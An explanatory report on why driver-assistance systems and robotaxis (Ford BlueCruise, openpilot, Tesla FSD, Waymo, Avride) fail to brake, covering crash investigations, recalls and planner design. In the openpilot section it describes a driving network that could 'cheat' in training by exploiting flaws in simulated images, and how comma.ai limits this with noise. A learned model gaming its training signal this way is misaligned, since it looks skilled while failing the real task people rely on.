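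Automatic emergency braking had no such speed cut-off, but it required high confidence from the radar and camera together. Ford's representatives said they would not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes, which included high speed and darkness.

The Philadelphia car recorded the Hyundai as the vehicle ahead only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 13 m away. Even without the rule, braking could have done almost nothing by then, so the late detection is enough to explain why the car didn't brake. The car may have been tracking the Hyundai earlier, though, since the module recorded only the object it had selected as the vehicle ahead. The San Antonio car recorded less, so it is harder to tell whether it failed to detect the Honda or detected it and followed the rule against responding.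 Learned systems can also hit stationary vehicles, as openpilot's crashes show, so the outcome alone isn't enough to tell what kind of software made the decision.

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for about one second in total. He mostly looked at the central screen, where he had been following directions to a charging station. The car had warned him twice in the previous half-minute, but even a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the next warning.

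The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, was driving 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and was probably using her phone. She appears to have held it near the top of the steering wheel, where the monitoring camera could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road.

The NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise was on. Ford's manual warned that adaptive cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it didn't mention that the system would not respond to stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. A driver who had watched the car slow for stopped traffic at 40 mph could reasonably have expected it to do the same at 70 mph.

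## openpilot and Tesla Full Self-Driving: driver assistance built around one network

Ford's engineers wrote the rule that stopped BlueCruise from slowing for stationary vehicles at high speed. In openpilot and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a neural network makes more of the decision about when to brake. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver has to watch the road and brake if the network fails to.

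openpilot comes from comma.ai, a company that George Hotz founded in 2015. It runs on a device that owners install in their existing cars, and it supports more than 325 models, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). Anyone can read openpilot's code and see which braking decisions are learned. Tesla keeps its code private.

### Two ways openpilot sets its speed

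In Chill mode, the standard setting, openpilot works like adaptive cruise control. It holds the speed the driver has set unless it detects a slower vehicle ahead, known as the lead. A neural network looks for the lead in the camera image, and many cars also have radar. Hand-written code then calculates how hard to accelerate or brake.

An older version of this code, *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, makes a new plan 20 times a second. In outline, a planner of this kind needs a gap of

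gap = v·T + (v² − u²) / (2b) + s

where v is the car's speed, u the lead's speed, T the following time, b a comfortable braking rate and s the space left once both have stopped. Take T = 1.45 s, b = 2.5 m/s² and s = 6 m. At 65 mph (105 km/h), the car needs 48 m behind a lead travelling at the same speed, but 217 m if the lead is stationary. To stop comfortably, it therefore has to detect a stopped vehicle more than four times as far away as one it is simply following.

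comma.ai added a second setting, Experimental mode, in *openpilot 0.9.0*. Here the network predicts the speed a human would choose, and the car slows for bends, red lights and stop signs even without a lead. The driver's set speed becomes an upper limit. The code for following a lead stays active. comma.ai described the mode as an early test feature and warned that "frequent mistakes are expected".

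In openpilot, the decision to brake is learned only in Experimental mode. In Chill mode, the network mainly detects objects, and hand-written code decides whether to brake for them. If the network misses a parked car, that code won't brake for it, even when the code works as designed.

In Experimental mode, openpilot can stop for a parked car if its network either reports the car as a lead or predicts that a human would slow down. Both outputs depend on one shared layer, through which comma.ai passes the information for all its driving outputs. If that layer doesn't encode the parked car, both will probably miss it. Radar gives more independent protection on the cars that have it.

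Third parties can also modify openpilot. Batpilot's *Dynamic Experimental Control (DEC)* describes one such modification, which switches between the two modes automatically according to driving conditions. So knowing which software a car was running may not be enough to tell which mode it was in at a given second.

### Limited braking and stationary vehicles

In *Limitations*, comma.ai warns that openpilot may not perform as intended in situations that require abrupt braking, because its design limits how hard it can slow the car. The company gives no figure there, but an earlier version of openpilot capped braking on some Toyotas at 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²), about half the deceleration of a firm stop.

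The same list includes stationary vehicles in the lane, and a lead vehicle that changes lanes and reveals a stationary one. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* gives almost the same warning about the company's cruise control, especially at speeds above 50 mph (80 km/h).

Suppose a van changes lanes and reveals a stopped car 100 m ahead of a vehicle doing 65 mph. With a half-second delay, firm braking at 6 m/s² stops the vehicle in about 85 m. With the same delay, braking at 2.9 m/s² means the vehicle hits the stopped car at about 41 mph (66 km/h). The software could detect the stopped car, decide to brake immediately and still cause a serious crash unless the driver or the vehicle's own automatic emergency braking system brakes harder.

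The planner code also delays its collision warning until it has counted three predicted collisions, because the radar is "glitchy", according to a programmer's comment. At 20 plans a second, the delay is about a tenth of a second, far less than Uber's one-second pause, and it affects only the warning.

comma.ai announced better detection of lead cars in *openpilot 0.10*, which kvynlim, in *comma.ai openpilot*, dates to August 2025. It also said that by version 1.0 it intended to move the network's control of speed from Experimental mode into Chill mode. Another release had already let the network stop the car from accelerating in Chill mode when a human would be unlikely to press the accelerator, such as on the approach to a traffic light. With each of these steps, the network has more influence over speed in the mode that comma.ai recommends for reliability.

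### How openpilot learns to slow down

comma.ai trains the network on driving recorded by its customers' devices. When it introduced Experimental mode, the company wrote that it had never explicitly told its models about traffic lights or stop signs, yet they had learned to obey them. This saves a great deal of labelling. It also makes a correct stop harder to interpret, because a network that stops at a red light may be responding partly to the cars stopped in the next lane.

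Small errors grow when a network learns only from recordings, so comma.ai trains openpilot's network in a simulator where its outputs determine the next image it receives. For openpilot 0.9.0, the simulator took a recorded image, estimated the distance to each point in it, and redrew the scene from the simulated car's new position. If the network braked later than the human had, a parked lorry appeared larger in the next image than in the recording.

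The redrawn images contain flaws, and a network could use them to work out how far the simulated car had strayed from the human's path. It would then look skilled in training but have nothing to go on in a real car. comma.ai calls this cheating, and it is a form of causal confusion. To limit it, the company adds random noise to the network's internal numbers during training. With n numbers and a signal-to-noise ratio S, the most information that can get through is

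C = (n / 2) × log₂(1 + S)

comma.ai set this to about 700 bits per image, which would hold roughly 88 letters of plain text. The limit leaves little room for clues about the simulator. It might also squeeze out faint signs of a hazard that rarely appears in training, such as a stationary car far ahead in a fast lane, though nobody has shown that this happens.

The same release replaced the part of the network that summarised earlier images. comma.ai had found that the old design caused lag and made the network slow to react to sudden changes. The network's structure caused these late reactions regardless of its training data.

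The other vehicles in a redrawn recording also cannot react to the simulated car. comma.ai's newer simulator is a neural network, called a world model, that generates the next images from earlier ones and the car's movement. In *openpilot 0.11*, which kvynlim dates to March 2026, the company announced a driving model trained entirely in this simulator.

The world model also supplies the target trajectory for training the driving network. It receives information about where the human driver ended up a few seconds later and proposes a trajectory that leads there. The driving network has to match that trajectory without the information about the future. If the human stopped behind a parked lorry and the simulated car is still going too fast, the target trajectory involves harder braking than the human's. Training can therefore include recoveries from late braking that are rare in the recordings.

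The method still depends on the recordings. If few of them show a vehicle stopped in a fast lane, the world model has little data for generating one realistically, and the driving network gets little training in stopping for it.

openpilot's software tests do include approaches to stopped vehicles in both modes, as Qodo's *Testing Longitudinal Control Behaviors in OpenPilot* describes. Tests of the speed controller can establish that it brakes once it knows about a stopped vehicle. Whether the network would notice a police car parked on a dark road is a separate question.

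### Five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26007, covering about 30,000 comma.ai devices. In five crashes, cars with these devices had hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that two of the crashes killed a total of three people and four of the five injured 11 others. NHTSA's early view was that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles. That wording covers both a failure to see them and a failure to brake for them.

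Lambert, who writes for the news site Electrek, looked for the five crash reports in NHTSA's public data and found four. One describes a fatal crash in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026, when a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped emergency vehicle. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a third-party version of openpilot.

State police described what appears to be the same crash, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). A marked police car stood empty in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another crash. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died.

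The causes of all five crashes are undetermined, and no public record shows which mode was active in any of them. Infobae reports that NHTSA still has to establish which combination of hardware and software each car was using. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* describes the system as "powered on or engaged" at the time, but a device can be on without controlling the car. On some models, openpilot only steers and the manufacturer's cruise control sets the speed.

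The logs could narrow this down. In the older planner code, openpilot publishes with each plan whether it had a lead, what determined the speed, whether it triggered a collision warning, and the speeds and accelerations it intended. If a crashed car's device kept the same record, an investigator could interpret it roughly as follows:

| Record before the crash | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Chill mode, no lead | The system did not detect the stopped vehicle |
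| Experimental mode, no lead, steady planned speed | The network neither detected the vehicle as a lead nor chose to slow |
| Lead present, steady planned speed | The system had the wrong distance or speed for the lead, or the planner was at fault |
| Lead present, strong braking planned | The system detected the vehicle too late, or the braking limit was too low |

FrogPilot's developers may have changed any of these steps, so a fault in their version might not exist in comma.ai's. The fault could also come from parts they did not change. Replaying the camera images through both versions would help show which is the case.

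comma.ai and Hotz did not respond to TechCrunch's requests for comment. Hotz has clashed with the regulator before. When NHTSA asked about a planned product in 2016, he cancelled it and released the software as open source. Lambert points out that in opening the current investigation, NHTSA quoted comma.ai's promises of "hands free driving" and of software that can drive "for hours without intervention". The company's own instructions require the driver to be ready to take over at any moment.

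### Tesla's end-to-end network and red lights

Tesla has described a more complete change than comma.ai's. In its release notes for FSD version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, the company wrote that a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Tesla later extended the approach to highways. These statements show that a network chooses the trajectory, but not what hand-written limits remain or how the network weighs a needless stop against a missed one.

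In October 2025, NHTSA opened PE25012, an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA (2025) listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, with no deaths. The agency had counted at least 80 violations by December, when it asked Tesla for detailed records.

Many of the reports concern red lights. In six crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with another vehicle, and four of those crashes caused injuries. Another 18 complaints and one media report alleged that the car failed to stop fully, stay stopped, or correctly detect the signal and show it on the driver's display.

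In some incidents, the car stopped completely, then drove into the intersection while the light was still red. The network may have misread the light as green, or responded to something that often accompanies a green light, such as a car moving off in the next lane. The car may also have stopped only for the vehicle ahead, without responding to the light at all. The published summaries are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

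An end-to-end system may use one set of outputs to draw the driver's display and another to drive. If the display showed a red light while the car drove on, that wouldn't prove that the driving outputs had taken the light into account.

Several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. The repetition suggests that something there, perhaps the position of the signals, regularly caused the software to err. Tesla has since taken action at that intersection, but a fix for one location is little evidence that the software works at others with a similar layout.

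The other main group of reports involves Teslas entering lanes for oncoming traffic. Some crossed double yellow lines, and others tried to turn the wrong way onto a road despite warning signs. These are mostly steering errors, although braking might have prevented some of the danger.

### Level crossings and poor visibility

NHTSA also included railway level crossings in PE25012. In September 2025, NBC News had reported on Tesla drivers who said that FSD had failed to stop for flashing lights or lowering gates. It interviewed six of them, some of whom had recorded the failures on video. These accounts show that the failure happens, but not how often, because drivers seldom post videos of ordinary stops.

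Level crossings are difficult for imitation learning because usually no train is coming and the human driver continues with little or no braking. A network that never stopped at crossings would still match the recorded driving nearly all the time. Nobody outside Tesla has shown that a shortage of stopping examples caused the reported failures. The network may instead have misread the lights or gates.

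A second investigation, engineering analysis EA26002, covers how FSD handles reduced visibility. NHTSA (2026) opened it in March 2026. Tesla's software is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver, and NHTSA is assessing whether it does so in time. The suspected fault is therefore at an earlier step, in seeing the road and warning the driver, rather than in choosing to continue past a visible hazard.

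If the software doesn't recognise that glare or fog has hidden the road, the network has much the same problem as Motional's planner near the cyclist. Its inputs may resemble an empty road, and retraining can't add information the cameras didn't capture.

An alert also has to come well before the hazard appears. At 65 mph in fog with 80 m of visibility, the car reaches a stopped vehicle less than three seconds after the vehicle comes into view. A driver who takes two seconds to respond covers 58 m and needs another 70 m to stop. An alert when visibility drops would at least give the driver a chance to slow down before a hazard appears.

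### Why drivers miss a missed stop

comma.ai and Tesla both rely on the driver to step in. But a driver who lets the car handle an ordinary stop doesn't know that it has failed until it should already have begun to brake. From that point until the driver has to be braking hard, the time left is

t = (v / 2) × (1/a₁ − 1/a₂)

where a₁ is the car's usual braking rate and a₂ is the driver's hardest braking. With a₂ = 6 m/s², this gives:

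| Speed | Car usually brakes at 2 m/s² | Car usually brakes at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.4 s | 0.7 s |
| 50 km/h | 2.3 s | 1.2 s |
| 105 km/h | 4.9 s | 2.4 s |

In that time, the driver has to notice that the car isn't slowing, decide that it won't, and move a foot to the brake. The first signs are small, because half a second into a gentle stop at 2 m/s², the car would be only 3.6 km/h slower and 25 cm further back than if it hadn't braked. The software also doesn't start every stop at the same distance, so a short delay may look normal.

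In the simulator experiment that the NTSB cited, distracted drivers took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard. At 50 km/h, in a car that usually brakes at 2 m/s², a driver with that response time would have 0.3 seconds to realise that the car wasn't stopping. If the car usually brakes at 3 m/s², a two-second response is too slow.

A driver could gain time by braking before the car normally would, but this would mean taking over at nearly every stop.

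Drivers get even less warning when the car sets off from a red light. Suppose it accelerates at 1.5 m/s² and cross traffic passes 5 m beyond the stop line. If the driver brakes after two seconds, the car stops after 3.8 m, but if the driver takes 2.5 seconds, it travels 5.9 m, into the path of the traffic. NHTSA focused on this problem in PE25012, asking whether sudden actions by FSD leave the driver enough time to supervise. Some drivers complained that they received no warning.

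Rare failures are also harder to watch for. In a hypothetical example, a system misses one stop in 1,000 and its driver catches 95% of the misses, so one stop in 20,000 ends in a crash. An improved version misses only one stop in 10,000, but the driver comes to trust it and catches only 60% of the misses. The crash rate therefore falls by only a fifth, to one stop in 25,000.

In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, approached a tractor-trailer crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked or tried to avoid the truck, and the driver died (Fortune, 2022). The crash predates Tesla's end-to-end network, so it is evidence that the human backup is weak but not evidence about learned planning.

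Driver-facing cameras can help detect inattention, but they can't confirm that a driver who is facing the road has noticed a missed stop. comma.ai has trained its monitoring network partly to predict whether a driver is about to take some control of the car, and a 2026 update improved its detection of phones. The company still warns in *Limitations* that the system can't always tell when a driver is tired or inattentive.

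When Tesla recalled Autopilot in December 2023, it acknowledged that the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, according to Quartz. Tesla added alerts to encourage drivers to pay attention. NHTSA later questioned the remedy, partly because owners had to opt in to some of it and could reverse it.

### Tesla's replies and crash rates

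Tesla often attributes crashes to the driver. *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (Marquette Law School, 2026) describes a case in which a Model 3 left the road and killed a woman inside her house. According to early reports, a driver-assistance system was engaged. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI and software, replied that the car was travelling at 73 mph (117 km/h) and that the driver had manually overridden the system. If he is right, the network did not decide to keep going. Tesla made this claim while police and NHTSA were still investigating.

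Outsiders usually can't check such an account. Manufacturers must report certain crashes in which driver assistance was active within 30 seconds of impact, so a report doesn't prove that the system was in control at impact. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total, according to Electrek. These numbers are high partly because Teslas cover many miles with driver assistance on.

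Electrek found that in one report on a fatal crash, Tesla confirmed that the system was engaged and gave a speed of 55 mph, but redacted the crash description and software version. Tesla redacts the same information in 99.9% of its reports. Without the version number, the public can't tell whether the car was using the end-to-end network or older software. NHTSA has also investigated Tesla for submitting some reports months late, when they were due within five days.

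Goodall (2023) argues that crash rates published by manufacturers such as Tesla can't be compared meaningfully with wider crash data unless both define crashes and distance driven consistently. Road type alone can create a large difference in crash rates. Suppose highways have one crash per four million miles and city streets one per million, with or without driver assistance. If 90% of assisted miles but only 30% of manual miles are on highways, the assisted cars will have a 58% lower crash rate, even though the assistance has no effect.

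Even a fair comparison of crash rates would measure the car and driver together. When a driver brakes for a red light that the network was about to run, the network's error doesn't appear in the crash rate. Outsiders could work out how often the network misses a stop only if Tesla published those interventions, along with a replay of what the car would have done without them.

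## Waymo's recalls for school buses and flooded roads

A Waymo robotaxi has no human driver to brake if its software fails to. If the software makes a wrong decision, every car in the fleet can repeat it until Waymo changes the software or keeps its cars away from that situation. Waymo changed the software after its cars passed stopped school buses in autumn 2025, and it restricted where and when the cars could drive after one drove into a flood in April 2026, but both problems recurred.

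### Why stopped cars drove on

A US school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign when it is letting children on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report of one such incident. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, crossed in front of it near students who were getting off, turned left and drove past the stop arm on the other side of the bus.

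The Austin school district had better evidence than most, because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described a Waymo car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. As Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports, the district wanted the company to halt service around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until its cars obeyed the law, but Waymo refused.

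Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have long had a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path.

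According to Waymo, the feature had caused no such trouble before the August release. After the company changed one part of the system, an older part began to produce a dangerous result.

Waymo's first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm folded back. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. On 2 December, two weeks after finishing the repair, Waymo decided to file a recall.

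### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Austin school officials soon reported at least three more incidents that happened after the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026, and its preliminary account of one incident gives a different cause from the recall.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin met a school bus coming the other way with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still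 out.

The car's decision to stop was right, and the agent's answer was wrong. But Waymo had also designed a system in which one wrong answer could release the car from a correct stop. Suppose the car's cameras make it 90% sure that the signals are active, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives odds of

9 × (0.02 / 0.98) = 0.18

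There is still a 16% chance that the signals are active, which is far too high to justify driving past a bus that is loading children. A second "No" from another agent would cut the chance to about 0.4%, but only if the two agents' mistakes were unrelated. Two agents looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake.

These percentages are invented, and the NTSB doesn't report the car's confidence level. The car may have been unable to identify the signals, or it may send this question at every bus. NHTSA had asked Waymo in December what criteria the car and the remote staff each use to decide whether the car may proceed.

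The November update was meant for cases in which a car drove on because its software classified it as being in the way. The update could have worked as intended without preventing the incident on 12 January. The NTSB is also investigating a car that passed an Austin bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### Whether the update worked

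Waymo believed in December 2025 that the update had "meaningfully improved performance", according to Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the remedy was adequate. It said it did so because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025.

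That reason is weaker evidence than it looks. About 40 school days passed between the first known case and the end of the update, and roughly 170 more passed before the query opened. If the cars had met buses equally often in both periods, about half of the incidents would have come after the update even if the rate had fallen by three quarters. Waymo's fleet also grew, and school districts and reporters had started to look for violations.

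A fairer measure would be

rate = buses passed illegally / stopped buses encountered

calculated separately for the software before August 2025, the faulty release and the updated version. NHTSA had asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but the notice that opened the query gives neither number. Investigators would also have to separate incidents like the one on 12 January from those in which the car decided to go on by itself, because a change to the planner cannot correct a remote agent's answer.

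However, even a large improvement wouldn't settle whether the remedy was adequate, since cars kept passing buses after it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone outside the company can trust its next announcement of a fix. He doesn't claim to know the root cause.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The car detected the water and classified it as potentially impassable, but only slowed down before driving in, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems because they might also drive into floodwater on other fast roads.

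The flooded-road recall is a clearer example of missed braking than the school-bus recall, because the car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. Waymo didn't explain why, but the software may have been unable to tell how deep the water was. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle but not enough when the water could float the car. Because puddles are far more common, a planner that considers only probability, or copies what drivers usually do on wet roads, could slow down when it should stop.

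On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and new maps to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. This made a car less likely to reach deep water, but didn't change how it would respond if it did.

The restrictions also depend on someone foreseeing the flood. On 20 May, more than 2 inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and flooding stranded several Waymo cars. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Waymo said one car needed recovery, "a handful" of others were held up for a time, and the streets had flooded before the weather service issued any advisory. The company didn't answer a question about how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. One passenger said her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over into a flooded church car park, which the restrictions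 on fast roads would not have covered.

Waymo suspended service in five cities, and Atlanta was without it for a week. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called the pause responsible but said a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather.

A permanent repair requires deciding how much water should stop a car, and setting the limit too low or too high causes problems. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked a lane, apparently because of water on the road. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, witnesses said that human drivers in the next lane got through easily. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied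 a final remedy and told the company to file an amended report.

### What Waymo has disclosed about its driving model

Waymo has described a learned driving model and a separate layer that validates the model's output before the car acts on it. This description and Waymo's earlier statements about machine learning in its fifth-generation system make it likely that learned components were involved in both failures. However, neither recall establishes that a learned component was at fault, and Waymo left the cause field blank in both filings.

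The school-bus filing comes closer than the flood filing to identifying a learned component, because it attributes the fault to a new method of predicting what other road users intend. Waymo has published neural networks for this task, so the new method may well have been a retrained network. But the fault also required the feature for priority vehicles, which could be a hand-written rule. The flood filing doesn't identify which part of the software made the vehicle continue.

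Waymo doesn't mention the validation layer in either filing, so it isn't clear why it accepted these trajectories. A layer that mainly checks for collisions would probably accept a clear path past a bus, even though the manoeuvre is illegal. Waymo stressed in its school bus filing that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

### Why a repair can miss the next case

Engineers can usually fix a hand-written rule by editing it, although the edit may have side effects. They retrain a network by adding examples of the right behaviour, and this training adjusts numbers the network also uses in other situations.

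A toy network shows both ways this can go wrong. It has a weight for each of three features (a yellow body, flashing red lights and a stop arm) and adds up the weights of the features it detects. The car stops if the total is above 1.

| Weight of each feature | Bus with all three visible | Bus with its stop arm hidden | Yellow tow truck with red lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (before retraining) | 0.90, drives on | 0.60, drives on | 0.60, drives on |
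| 0.40 (after some retraining) | 1.20, stops | 0.80, drives on | 0.80, drives on |
| 0.55 (after more retraining) | 1.65, stops | 1.10, stops | 1.10, stops needlessly |

The first round of retraining corrects the car's response to the example that engineers had recorded, but not to the bus whose stop arm is out of view. The second round corrects both but also makes the car stop for a tow truck. With only these features, no weights could separate the tow truck from the bus whose stop arm is out of view. A real network has far more features and can learn finer distinctions if its training includes examples of them.

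Experiments have found similar trade-offs in research planners. For example, a collision penalty made Huang and colleagues' planner better at merging but worse at overtaking.

Waymo's freeway recalls suggest that new variants of a failure can still occur after a repair in commercial service too. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. By 29 June, the company had updated its whole driverless fleet so that the cars recognised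 these zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed down in them.

In November, California's motor-vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways after more of its cars entered construction zones. Three did so in Burlingame on separate occasions, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo halted freeway service nationwide and filed a new recall on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says the company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy. Waymo hasn't said whether the June update involved retraining or whether the November incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones.

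Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. As with the school buses, the car set off again too soon, a fault that a test would miss if it ended once the car stopped.

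Developers can guard against side effects by running every new version through a large set of earlier scenarios. This catches a side effect only if the set includes the affected situation and the test runs long enough. Waymo validates its releases, but the August 2025 version still reached the public with the school-bus fault.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue of five and was crossing quickly between that car and a large SUV stopped in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph school zone. It braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She reported minor injuries and did not need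 an ambulance.

The NTSB and NHTSA have opened investigations, but neither has determined a cause. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the speed at impact, how hard the car braked or how far away the girl was when she came into view. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether the car braked late.

The investigators could also ask whether the car should have slowed down before the girl appeared. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 8.6 m to stop from 17 mph but only 3.9 m from 10 mph. A careful driver might have expected children to step out from a queue of cars outside a school in the morning. If the planner gave too little weight to that possibility, the error came before she was visible, however quickly the car then reacted.

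### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo mainly responds to criticism by saying that its cars crash less often than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the company claims 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. The 92% reduction leaves about one twelfth as many crashes, which matches the "12 times fewer" in Waymo's statement on the school-bus recall. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company was claiming a 13-fold reduction in crashes involving pedestrians, based on 170 million driverless miles.

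These figures are weak evidence of how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, because a car can pass many stopped buses illegally without hitting anyone. In what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis, Koopman estimates that Waymo's record of school-bus violations is much worse than that of human drivers, perhaps ten times worse. Human drivers break the same law. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, one was a Waymo and five had human drivers. When Waymo's safety board decided on the recall, it also considered how often human drivers pass buses improperly, but the filing doesn't give the rate.

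Koopman also points out that a company's safety record comes from miles driven on many versions of its software. He argues that if the school-bus failures were new in autumn 2025, safe miles on earlier versions did not predict them. Waymo traced the fault to the August release in its filing, which supports this view. An average over all miles can hide such a change. If a faulty version accounts for 10% of the miles and doubles the crash rate, the overall rate rises by only 10%.

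Waymo's cars could therefore be safer than human drivers overall but worse than they are at stopping for school buses. How many miles of driving a company needs to support a claim about overall safety is a separate statistical problem.

### Avride's crashes and recall

Avride, a smaller company, runs some of its cars on Uber's ride-hailing service, with an operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened an investigation into its driving system on 6 May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Staff at the agency watched video of each crash. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), the cars had:

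- changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, or directly into them
- failed to slow or stop for slow or stationary vehicles ahead
- failed to slow for vehicles entering their lane
- hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane

NHTSA wrote that this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". A collision penalty that is too low could make a planner this assertive, but a car that hits a stationary object may also have failed to detect it.

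Avride filed a recall for 223 vehicles in August. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) shows that the recall covers only sideways movements that leave too little room for a vehicle in the next lane. The defect Avride described does not include the missed braking in NHTSA's list, which consists of failures to slow or stop for something ahead, so the recall is not evidence that the company has repaired those failures.

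Avride attributed the defect to software that could carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". It didn't say whether a neural network chose them. The updated software restricts which lanes the car may move into and blocks a lane change when it identifies a possible conflict. Avride had finished installing these limits by 27 April, before NHTSA opened its investigation. It later began adding a collision warning for the operator, in case the car still tried to make such a manoeuvre.

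## Rule-based checks that can overrule a learned planner

A rule-based check is hand-written software that inspects a learned planner's trajectory and can replace it before the car follows it. In Motional's road tests, rules like these stopped the car when following the planner's trajectory would have hit a cyclist. Developers can read a short set of rules, test each one and sometimes prove what it does, which is much harder with a large neural network.

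### How a check replaces a trajectory

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, its learned planner has chosen to hold that speed, and a parked van blocks the lane ahead. In each planning cycle:

1. The planner passes its trajectory to the check.
2. The check applies its rules, for example by calculating whether the car's outline would overlap the van's at any moment in the next few seconds.
3. If the trajectory passes, the car follows it.
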